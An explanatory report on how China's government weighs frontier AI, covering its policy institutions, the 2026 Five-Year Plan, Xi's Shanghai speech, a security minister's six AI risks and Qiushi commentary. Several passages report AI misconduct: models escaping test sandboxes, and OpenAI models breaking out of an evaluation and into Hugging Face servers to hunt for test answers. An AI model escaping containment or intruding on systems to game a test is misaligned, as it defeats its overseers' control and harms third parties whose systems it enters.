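# How China's government weighs frontier AI: state power, stability and competition with the United States

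## Who makes AI policy in China, and how to read what they publish

Nearly all the companies that build the most capable AI models are based in China or the United States. The Chinese Communist Party, which directs the Chinese state, has treated AI as a national priority since 2017. Its leaders expect AI to raise productivity, strengthen the armed forces and make China less dependent on foreign suppliers. They also see it as a danger to public order, the country's infrastructure and the Party's own rule. In software security, the same AI ability can be both useful and dangerous.

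On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. It had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video and sound library. Anyone who finds such a flaw can repair it or break in through it, so Anthropic withheld the model from the public and let a small group of large American companies and the Linux Foundation use it to repair their systems first. No Chinese firm was in the group. In ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, analysts in China at the consultancy IDC say bluntly that Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government offices rely heavily on the kinds of software in which Mythos had already found serious flaws, and that Chinese security firms would have to find and patch those flaws on their own. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the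 world*, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials in Beijing came to fear the model as an offensive weapon and resented that they could not get it even for ordinary use.

Chinese companies are also developing AI that finds software flaws. The security firm 360 uses such tools, though the analyst Eugenio Benincasa told SecurityWeek that they did not yet appear to match Mythos. He was more worried about Chinese law, which requires companies and researchers to report the flaws they find to government agencies before publishing them. Those agencies can then use the flaws to break into foreign networks, as Benincasa also explained in Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026). Better Chinese tools for finding flaws therefore help both the country's defenders and its state hackers.

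In a September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) noted that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China and did not mention China's own offensive operations. Jia Zijian, the founder of a Singapore-based AI company, said in Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) that the Americans feel exposed if China's models are strong enough, and that China is exposed if American models are strong and it lacks defences. The obvious remedy for Beijing is a stronger Chinese model, but others could steal or misuse that model, and its own operators could lose control of it.

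### The main terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the effort to build the next ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Superintelligence would be far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean just general-purpose AI, which today's chatbots arguably already are.

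Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the same. The worry is that this progress could outrun the people supervising it. Loss of control (*shikong*) means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Wang Lihong, an official at China's internet regulator, cited incidents that point in this direction at a press conference covered in Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. Wang said that during safety tests, some frontier models had escaped their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold them, and entered real outside systems.

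The Chinese term "political security" has no close English equivalent. It means the safety of Communist Party rule, the socialist system and the official ideology. Chen's essay lists six AI risks and puts political security first, ahead of cyberattacks. Chen had in mind "hostile forces" that use AI to fabricate political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Cowhig (2026), who translated the essay, explains that the fear is of persuasive, human-seeming arguments cheap enough for a hostile network to produce on an industrial scale. When Chinese officials speak of AI and "security", political security is often part of what they mean, and sometimes most of it.

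### Who decides

Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, and the Politburo, a body of some two dozen senior leaders, set the direction of AI policy. Sheehan maps the bureaucracy beneath them in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, but warns that outsiders can hardly see its turf wars and that parts of the map are informed speculation. In Sheehan's account, the Party holds the real power even when a state ministry signs the document, because the ministries report to Party commissions and have Party committees inside them.

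The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the big development plans. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), had little to do with AI policy until ChatGPT alarmed the leadership about the gap with the United States. The leaders then apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though they never announced this and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works. The NDRC also leads AI Plus, the State Council programme of August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and much of the technical work on standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology, once the lead agency on AI, now mainly advises the leadership on where the science is going and funds large projects.

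The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the AI services that the public can use. It is also the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, which gives it close access to the top leadership. Companies must register their models with the CAC and put them through tests before release. According to Sheehan, for most of the past five years the CAC focused mainly on what it calls content security, which means ensuring that chatbots don't give people a way around existing internet censorship. Over roughly the last two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have also taken up other risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions) and loss of human control.

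Two other institutions approach AI as a security matter. The Ministry of State Security, Chen's ministry, combines foreign intelligence with secret policing at home and helps evaluate AI's cyber risks. Greitens (2025) found that it had become more visible under Xi and apparently more influential. The People's Liberation Army wants AI for what Chinese planners call "intelligentised" warfare. The defence publisher Janes counts this among the military priorities of the current Five-Year Plan.

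Private companies, though, build nearly all of the leading models, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments on the Five-Year Plan, Charles Sun of Yale argued that the state influences these firms by changing what is profitable, rather than by ordering them to build particular models. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that run on Chinese chips. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said publicly that the company wants to create AGI. Because the state and the companies play different roles, his statement is good evidence of DeepSeek's intentions but rather weak evidence of the Politburo's.

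### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 plan

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to bring China to a "world-leading level" by 2030. Foreign governments took it as the start of a race. The specialists who translated it were less sure how to read it. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* recalls that their interpretations included a legacy of central planning, "not a moonshot", and a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the plan's drafters. The science ministry probably led the drafting and certainly led the implementation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy. In 2017, Chinese AI firms received 48% of the world's equity investment in AI.

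The Politburo has held two collective study sessions on AI. At these sessions, an outside expert lectures the leaders on a single subject and Xi gives a speech. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says they happen about every six weeks, so two on AI in more than a decade is not many. One was held at the end of October 2018. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) names the lecturer as Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who also advised on carrying out the 2017 plan. Xi described developing AI faster as a way of "winning the initiative in international technological competition", as quoted in CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL*.

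By the next session, on 25 April 2025, ChatGPT had come out and Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Xi now stressed self-reliance and practical application, according to a translation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. He also asked for systems for technical monitoring, risk assessment and emergency response, which China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments* lists alongside the call for new laws and ethical guidelines.

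China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. The Party's Central Committee had already shaped and approved it, as the Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) explains. The plan's passage on managing AI risks closely follows what Xi told the Politburo eleven months earlier, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a line-by-line reading by the newsletter AI Safety in China. The plan gives AI far more room than the previous one did. Martin Chorzempa, in the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions, up from six in the 2021 plan, though the newsletter counted only 30 in the new plan.

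On capability, the planners want more computing power, more efficient ways to train models, and chips and software that China controls itself. They propose to study the feasibility of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. They also speak of "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in the wording of EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in a sentence that also covers agents, robots and swarms. The Chinese phrase is imprecise, and translators differ over it. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo translates it as artificial general intelligence, while Johanna Costigan prefers "general-purpose AI" and points out that the government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for that year alone, leaves the idea out. The clause sets no date or target. It does show that the goal is acceptable in official language, which was hardly clear before. The newsletter could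 find only one earlier appearance at this level, a brief mention at a Politburo meeting in 2023.

On safety, the government promises to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments of AI systems, and to manage risk over a system's whole life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This is more than any earlier Five-Year Plan contained, but it is very general. The passage names only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as harms, and does not mention loss of control.

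### Which texts carry weight

Much of the confusion about Chinese intentions comes from quoting the wrong people. The authority of a comment depends on where its issuer stands in the institutional hierarchy, a basic rule that The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) attributes to Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics. For AI, the order is roughly as follows, from most to least authoritative.

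1. Speeches and instructions by Xi, such as the AI speech of July 2026. Even here there are grades. China Media Project's *When Does Xi Get a Byline?* (2025) distinguishes texts under Xi's own name, which are direct pronouncements, from the reports of the official news agency Xinhua, which tend to paraphrase. The public record of the 2025 study session is a Xinhua report.
2. Documents of the Central Committee and the State Council, including the Five-Year Plan and the AI Plus programme. The State Council issued AI Plus as "opinions", but officials and companies have to treat these as directives, as OODA Loop's *China’s State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* stresses.
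3. Rules and plans from ministries. They are narrower, and they contain most of the detail that companies must obey. It is worth looking at who signed: eight bodies put their names to MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which suggests wide agreement. It is also worth checking whether a text binds anyone. The CAC's governance framework of September 2026 treats loss of control as a core risk, but it is guidance and not law.
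4. Signed essays by ministers. Chen's appeared in the CAC's own magazine. It is strong evidence of what the Ministry of State Security thinks, and one would expect a security minister to dwell on threats.
5. Commentaries in the Party press, often under pen names. "Zhong Zuwen", for instance, is no person but the Party's Organization Department, as China Media Project's *Pen Names for Power Struggles* (2022) explains. A *People's Daily* editorial in the paper's own name ranks well above these, because the paper belongs to the Central Committee.
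6. Opinions of individual scholars, and commentary in the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid that foreign reporters quote far too readily. Miller denied that anything in it is authoritative.

A statement's weight depends on who made it, not on which outlet reported it. Wang's remarks about escaping models reached English readers through the *Global Times*, but he made them as a CAC official at a press conference, so they carry the authority of that office.

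Low-ranking texts can still be useful. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, told The China Project that unofficial commentary reveals the bounds of acceptable debate. Scholars can also often be more specific than a plan negotiated among dozens of agencies. A high-ranking text, meanwhile, will not necessarily be carried out. An essay published by the think tank CIRSD describes two opposite errors among foreigners: some dismiss Chinese AI rules because they think Xi can ignore them at will, and others cite the rules to support whatever they want their own government to do. Evidence of what the state spends and whom it punishes has to be checked separately.

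### One word, several meanings

The word "controllable" (*kekong*) shows why the speaker and the setting matter. At the 2025 study session, Xi called for an "autonomously controllable" (*zizhu kekong*, in CSET's translation) AI system directly after speaking of high-end chips and basic software. The phrase means that China should be able to build and run the technology even if foreign suppliers cut it off, so a system could meet this demand completely and still be dangerous. The Five-Year Plan uses "independent, controllable" in the same sense when it mentions an ecosystem of hardware and software.

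In November 2025 an official quoted by China Daily (2025) wanted AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable manner", then discussed legal red lines. "Controllable" now concerns how AI behaves and who answers for it. For the CAC, given its history, a controllable chatbot is primarily one that keeps to permitted political content. In March 2026 the industry minister said that AI must "remain under the control of people", which is closer to the Western idea of human oversight. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, a scholar's opinion piece from the Fudan Development Institute, pairs "controllability" with a warning that risks could spiral out of control if innovation runs ahead of governance.

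An English headline that Beijing wants "controllable AI" could therefore be about American chips, censorship or AI escaping human control. It is almost certainly about chips if the Chinese text has *zizhu* before the word for "controllable". If the text has "safe" and "reliable" there instead, the reader still has to check which ministry issued it.

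## What China's leaders say about AI's promise and danger

Chinese officials argue fairly consistently that China must develop advanced AI fast and that the state must control it at the same time. They say AI will largely decide how strong a country is, and that a country that falls behind in it cannot keep itself safe. Most of this argument appears in three sets of texts from 2026: Xi's July speech in Shanghai, the September essay by Minister of State Security Chen Yixin, and a run of articles from *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal.

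### Why China cannot afford to fall behind

Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, each of which had enabled "a giant leap" in economic and social development. If the comparison holds, AI will affect productivity in nearly every other industry, and therefore how much revenue a state can raise and what weapons it can buy.

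In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and a new arena for rivalry among major powers. He wants the state to treat it as a strategic industry, and he repeats Xi's instruction to "firmly retain the initiative" in both developing and governing it. At the April 2025 study session, Xi had asked for China's "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide" to be used for this purpose (Xinhua, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI*, 2025). Under that system, the state concentrates money, laboratories and companies on a goal it has picked.

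The next step in the argument, from strength to safety, rests on two kinds of exposure. The first is dependence on foreign suppliers. Yang Jianlei was unusually frank about this in *The Stronger AI Gets, What Do We Need More?* (2026), a set of essays in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*. Yang writes that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and that foreign technology giants dominate the main software frameworks for deep learning. Yang worries even more about a habit of "follower-style innovation". Chinese engineers are good at improving what others have started, but the core theories and breakthroughs, from deep learning to large models, have mostly come from the West.

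In November 2026, Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank tied to Chinese intelligence, wrote on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper that some countries exploit their technological lead to contain rivals. He said they decouple their economies, break supply chains and apply their laws abroad. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) notes that he named no country, though the United States fits the description closely. Fu wants China to reduce its dependence on foreign technology and stockpile strategic materials.

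The other risk is attack by someone else's AI. After Claude Mythos appeared in April 2026, it was harder to believe that a country some months behind the frontier loses sales and prestige but remains about as safe as before. Mythos still doesn't prove that China must match the best American models at everything, since a country could try to defend its software without doing so. Chinese officials' best reply is that the skill of finding software flaws came with a stronger general-purpose model, so a government cannot easily acquire the defensive part alone.

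If all this is right, holding back would not make China safer, because other countries would continue and China would face their systems with worse ones of its own. The officials therefore conclude that China must press ahead while keeping control, though it is unclear whether anyone can do both at full speed.

### Whether control costs speed

The standard official position is that AI development and security don't conflict. China's proposal for international rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), asked every country to "put equal emphasis on development and security", which still allowed for conflict between the two. By 2026, commentators were denying that there was any. Yang Zekun, a researcher at Renmin University, wrote in *Building a Just and Equitable Global AI Governance System* (2026), an essay for *Beijing Daily* on Xi's speech,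 that security is the precondition of development and not its opposite. The *Blue Book on AI Safety Governance* (2026), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, says that industry can grow well and sustainably only with a "security core" inside the "development flywheel".

Development and security do support each other in some cases. Hospitals and banks will not buy systems they cannot trust, so safety helps AI to spread. Chips made in China would relieve the shortage and prevent a foreign government from using chip supplies to apply pressure. Fu wants a national network that uses AI and large pools of data from different agencies to detect technological, financial and biological threats in real time, and better AI would presumably improve it.

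Innovation and risk-awareness support each other less well when a company has a finished model and a regulator wants another month of testing, or when an agent is useful because it can act without asking. Yang Zekun's metaphors suggest this conflict. He says that risk-awareness supplies innovation with "traffic lights" and a "safety valve", and a traffic light works by making people stop. He also warns against excessive restriction, using a Chinese idiom about giving up food for fear of choking, which implies that rules can block something valuable.

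Senior figures sometimes come close to admitting that developing AI faster adds risk. Premier Li Qiang told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026 that the faster innovation goes, the firmer the security defences must be, according to the Taiwanese site UDN's *Li Qiang on AI Governance* (2026). His remedy for the added risk is more defence at the same speed of innovation. Fu wrote that "technology runs ahead and institutions behind", so that risks build up where no rules yet exist. He wants faster lawmaking and, like Li, did not suggest slowing the technology.

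Chen ranks innovation above security in passing, calling innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". Developers must meet a baseline but need not exceed it, so this is a weaker demand than equal emphasis. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018 and still advises the state, told a forum in Hong Kong that development was the main thing and that various fears should not hold it back. The Russian site SIA's *Chinese Experts See No Need to Slow AI Development* takes his remarks from the *South China Morning Post*. Gao did accept restrictions in one case, for systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals, which amounts to loss of control.

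None of these officials explains whether safety or speed should come first when a safety measure would set China back several months against the United States. The lower-ranking press tends to deny that China faces this choice. When a *New York Times* opinion article predicted in November 2026 that Beijing would panic over AI and clamp down on its own companies, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* called the prediction fiction and credited China's progress to "well-considered policy guidance".

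### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi first appeared in person at the World AI Conference, an annual gathering in Shanghai, on 17 July 2026, when he gave a speech. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, that outsiders had seen only summaries of his fuller speeches on AI, which he gave to the Politburo. This time the government published the full text.

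Xi began with four questions for humanity. The first, in the official English version, is "How to get along with thinking machines?" The others concern security when algorithms take part in decisions, ethics, and how to share AI's benefits as the gap between rich and poor countries widens. Tang Shiqi, who runs the school of international studies at Peking University, took up the first question in *Answering the Questions of the Age on AI Development* (2026), from the Party journal *Qunzhong*. He wrote that AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human brain. People will of course not choose to obey it, he wrote, but he asked whether they can stay in charge of something cleverer than themselves. He left open whether intuition, morality and feeling will always belong to humans alone, and he expected relations with AI to be complex and dangerous until people treat one another better.

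Two months earlier, Yang Jianlei had taken a very different view in an essay, insisting that AI is a tool that extends human abilities and has no awareness of its own, and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. Xi's speech allows for both views. He spoke of thinking machines, then said that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity".

He addressed AI's dangers mainly in the second of his four recommendations, after one on openness and innovation. He said countries should take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. They should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and "ensure that AI is always under human control". This list closely follows what he told the Politburo in April 2025. Near the end he added a new point, that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

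#### Was Xi worried about misaligned AI?

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Arcesati found no earlier case of Xi speaking about loss of control over AI specifically, although in January 2026 he had raised it with the Politburo about future technologies in general. She took "inherent" risks as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in the models themselves, but she would not conclude that China's leaders share the fears of AI safety researchers abroad. In her reading, an essay published in *Qiushi* the day before the speech pointed to a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their judgment and power in a world full of AI. People could lose that kind of control by leaving everything to AI, even if it obeyed them perfectly.

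Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group saw "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". Chinese leaders used to put safety at the end of their remarks on AI or mention it only as a formality. Xi had now moved it up, and he had also discussed it at length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu argued that officials could treat the dangers of the most capable systems as remote while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, the dangers are closer, and a country that wants to lead on global rules has to show that it takes them seriously. Lu did not claim to know whether the change came from conviction or opportunism.

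Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China focused more on how officials will act on Xi's words than on what he believes. She expected tighter regulation, most likely more testing of models' capabilities before launch and stricter limits on what companies can release.

The wording supports Arcesati's caution. The Chinese terms behind "inherent and secondary" (*neisheng he yansheng*) mean roughly risks that arise inside a system and risks that follow from its use. A week after the speech, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website used the same pair of words for the built-in safety of AI agents and the risks of their applications. A model can have an inherent problem in this sense without having goals of its own, for example if it makes things up or someone has fed it poisoned data. The phrase about loss of control takes up half a sentence in the speech and is missing from the long summary by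 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The summary keeps the line about human control, so the drafters may only have thought that one such line was enough. The phrase appeared again later, when Li called in Wuzhen for measures against both the misuse of technology and the loss of control over it.

#### Open source and other countries' security

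Xi also asked governments to "encourage open source". This is hard to reconcile with permanent human control, because once a company has released an open-weight model, anyone can remove its safeguards and the company cannot take it back. Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, said in Wuzhen that users had already downloaded the company's open-weight Qwen models more than four billion times and built over 330,000 other models from them.

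Schaefer thinks that Xi sees the danger but isn't ready to give up the advantage. Cheap, open Chinese models are popular around the world, and the United States offers few good alternatives, so Beijing has a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. She says this may not last, because frontier models are becoming so expensive to train that companies will want to charge for them, and because each stronger model is riskier to give away. Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing might restrict access to some open models, though it was unclear whether officials feared how the models would behave or that Chinese know-how would leak.

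In the same paragraph where he discussed human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He did not name the United States, but the complaint is plainly about American export controls, which Washington justifies on national security grounds.

China's own concept of security is broad, which weakens its objection to countries using security to deny technology to others. Chen's essay invokes Xi's "holistic approach to national security", which treats ideology, technology and data as security matters. A month before the speech, *People's Daily* had called AI a "key variable" in national security, in *Safeguarding High-Quality AI Development with High-Level Security* (2026). Beijing could answer that it doesn't object to a country using security to protect itself. That distinction is real,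 but American officials would describe their chip controls as self-protection too.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's essay appeared on 13 September 2026 in the CAC's magazine, *Zhongguo Wangxin*. Its title mentions both a strong security barrier for AI and AI's "sound and orderly" development. Although Chen is the country's chief of counter-intelligence, he puts development ahead of danger when explaining Xi's views. Before he discusses the dangers, he sorts Xi's past statements on AI into eight points of guidance for officials to study. The first, on strategic position, is that AI is the leading technology of the present industrial revolution and drives progress in other fields. Next comes development policy, with national mobilisation, self-reliance and a preference for practical applications. Chen then turns to values, saying AI should serve people's welfare in areas such as education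 and healthcare.

His six risks follow. The fullest version is in the financial site JRJ's *China's State Security Minister: AI Brings Six Major Risks* (2026).

**Political security.** Chen starts with the scale of AI use. By June 2026 more than 500 million people in China used AI products, and Chinese models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes) a day. Chen sees this widespread use as exposure to the "hostile forces", who in Chen's account spread easily produced political rumours through deepfakes, machine-written posts and automated accounts. This is perhaps the essay's clearest hint of a trade-off, because the AI Plus programme is meant to increase AI use.

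**Cyber attack.** Citing Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, Chen describes a new stage in which attackers find software flaws on an industrial scale and AI runs both attack and defence automatically. He says some countries and organisations can already find many flaws, link them into a path of attack and carry out complicated break-ins. He also says that the cost and skill needed for an attack have fallen sharply, and that China's critical infrastructure is at serious risk.

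**Espionage and leaks.** Chen says foreign spies use AI to collect and analyse state data, business secrets and personal information. He also blames Chinese users for sending sensitive material abroad by typing it into foreign AI products. And he warns about the "lobster", a nickname for the open-source agent tools that became a craze in China early in 2026, because outsiders could take over the permissions that users had given these agents on their devices.

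**Technological monopoly.** Without naming the United States, Chen accuses "relevant countries" of using their lead in theory, model design and computing power to hold others back. The methods he lists are trade blacklists, technology controls, domination of industry standards and closed-source systems. This danger is unusual in a list of AI's dangers because the harm comes from having too little AI.

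**Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data could magnify existing prejudice, and misuse of personal data could destroy users' trust. When a system makes a decision automatically, it may be unclear who is responsible. Chen writes that laws, ethical principles and institutions often lag behind AI because it has moved so fast.

Chen argues that whoever uses algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he says AI moved from a supporting role to a key one.

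Chen's list does not include an AI that does something its operators did not want. Most of the harm on it comes from hostile forces, foreign spies, careless users and rival governments. The social risks come closest, but they involve biased or unaccountable systems, not ones that resist control. The omission is striking because two months earlier an American company had admitted that its own models had broken out of a test, and in the same month Chen's hosts at the cyberspace regulator listed loss of control among the core risks in their governance framework. The most likely explanation is Chen's job, since Fu, who has a similar background, lists similar new threats: deepfakes, the manipulation of public opinion and biased algorithms. The essay is therefore weak evidence that the whole leadership discounts the danger of AI escaping control.

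Chen wrote that people who misuse AI directly threaten political security. The charge is serious, but officials have said similar things about the internet for years. Foreign coverage overstated it. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) reported that Chen had warned AI could end Communist Party rule, but he did not forecast the Party's fall.

Chen's remedies begin with the Party's overall leadership. According to *Lianhe Zaobao*'s *China's State Security Minister Chen Yixin Names Six AI Risks*, he wants agencies to work together better, a regulatory platform for AI safety, earlier warning of new risks and regular guidance for companies and government offices. He also wants more research on chips, development frameworks and basic theory, shared pools of data, and a national network that sends computing work from the crowded east to data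 centres in the west. These last three are industrial policy, but Chen treats them as security measures, which follows from the official argument.

### *Qiushi* on machines that escape control

The theory journal has gone much further than Chen on loss of control. On 24 July 2026, a week after Xi's speech, its website published *Who Will Take the Blame for AI Possibly Getting out of Control?* (2026) under the name Zhong Yan, probably a pen name, as it sounds the same as the Chinese for "honest advice". The piece begins, "What humanity has long worried about has finally happened."

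The event was a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full abilities, researchers had loosened the safety restrictions but had not given the models direct access to the internet. The models found a flaw in their test environment and got out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, broke into its servers and searched them. Zhong compares them to a pupil who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

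Zhong's explanation would be familiar to Western safety researchers. Zhong writes that the models acted without malice and were removing obstacles to finishing a task, and retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that wants only to make paperclips and uses up the Earth to do it. More practically, Zhong argues that an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps in a way its designers never imagined, so checking that each instruction is safe does not make the whole result safe. Zhong cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that humans lose control completely and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated, and sides with those who call the risk real.

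Zhong accepts the danger and treats the escape as evidence for China's approach to AI. Zhong argues that Europe regulates so strictly that it stifles innovation, while the United States leaves AI to the market and neglects safety, and presents the escape as a result of that neglect. Leading companies, Zhong recommends, should develop AI prudently and add guardrails, and agents should have clear limits on what they may decide, with their actions traceable. Zhong rules out refusing to develop or use AI, and the piece ends by repeating Xi's objection to overstretched national security. The incident therefore leaves the official argument unchanged. Zhong does not consider whether a Chinese company running the same test would have done any better.

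#### The "intelligence explosion" article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* itself went further in an article warning of a *zhineng baofa*, usually translated as "intelligence explosion". AI safety researchers use that term for a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The article said that in such an event AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post surveying Chinese statements, reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

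Some Chinese readers understood the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". This milder reading is possible because *baofa* can describe any sudden surge, and Yang Jianlei had used it in June for the boom in deep learning. But a warning that AI might acquire its own goals and endanger human survival is alarming under either translation.

It is harder to tell how much authority the article has. *Qiushi* belongs to the Central Committee, and its editors would be very unlikely to print a claim about human extinction that the leadership found unacceptable. But the journal also publishes arguments that are not policy, and jacquesthibs notes that some may take this article as the journal's own view. The article does not call for anyone to slow down. It also came out three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, where the two discussed AI, so the editors may have published it partly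 for a foreign audience.

The idea had already appeared in the Party press. In January, *People's Daily* had published *Why Is the World Paying Attention to Superintelligence?* (2026), a conversation with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Early in November, another of the paper's commentators, Zhang Taofu, assured readers in *"Wuzhen Time": Giving AI a Heart* (2026) that humans still held the initiative until the "singularity" arrived, implying that they could lose it afterward. Alongside these pieces, the *Qiushi* article looks like a sharp step in a direction Party writers were already taking. It is good evidence that they are now allowed to discuss extinction in print, but only weak evidence that the Politburo has made preventing it a priority.

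The next issue, dated 1 December, carried a much higher-ranking text, a speech Xi had given to the Politburo a year earlier on governing the internet. The Hong Kong news service etnet's report on the speech (2026) quotes Xi as saying that if the Party cannot pass the test of the internet, it cannot pass the test of long-term rule, and that this was no exaggeration. He wanted stronger technical means to stop harmful information from spreading, and he listed deepfakes among the abuses to suppress. The speech was about the internet, so it cannot show how Xi ranks the dangers of AI, but the risk to Party rule he described is very close to the one Chen put first.

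## The view that Beijing is racing to build AGI

Several American researchers who specialise in Chinese policy documents think the official talk of seizing "the initiative" in AI reflects the Party's goal of building AGI before the United States does. They believe it has spent years organising laboratories and companies for this purpose. That would help to explain why Chinese officials readily describe the dangers of advanced AI but don't propose slowing down.

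### The case from Chinese plans

Johnson (2025) gives the fullest version of this view in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Johnson calls AGI a "top-priority project" of the Party's technology planners and starts with the State Council's 2017 plan, which lists "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research goals. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that scientists should venture into the uncharted zones of AI, and in April 2025 he urged it to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".

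Between those two speeches, local governments began to use the term openly. In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures to promote "general" AI, which included seeking "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province adopted a three-year action plan and helped run a contest for more than 300 teams, with large subsidies for some winners who set up there. In April 2025 Shanghai divided AGI into subfields, such as embodied intelligence (AI that learns by acting in a physical or simulated world).

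Johnson argues that these local experiments reached the centre of national policy in the summer of 2025. In June the industry ministry (MIIT) told its units to plan for both general and industry-specific large models, and in August the State Council issued the AI Plus policy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. AI Plus is mostly about everyday use, which looks like evidence against a race to AGI, but Johnson argues that Beijing wants both wide use and AGI and sees no conflict between them. In Johnson's view, wide use brings growth and political legitimacy, and frontier research would give China a general intelligence that no foreign government can cut off.

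The "new national system", the arrangement for mobilising the whole country that Xi invoked in 2025, links the two. As Johnson describes it, the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn the breakthroughs into products.

The clearest case of state sponsorship is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, or BIGAI. The city government guided its founding in 2020, two national ministries back it, and Peking and Tsinghua universities are its partners. It aims to build "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of a human. Its director, Zhu Songchun, is a computer-vision researcher who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhu thinks language models are a poor route to AGI because they need vast amounts of data for each small task, and he wants machines that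 do the reverse, "small data, big tasks". In 2023 he joined China's top political advisory body, where he proposed that the country treat AI as urgently as a nuclear weapons programme. The proposal reflects Zhu's own ambitions, and it suggests that he didn't think the state was treating AI that way yet.

### Routes that Americans may be missing

William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, has spent several years at CSET documenting this kind of research. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) state flatly in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China and the United States are racing to build AGI and that the Chinese government shares this goal with DeepSeek and other companies. They add that anyone who measures the race by chips and language models could miss a different kind of Chinese breakthrough.

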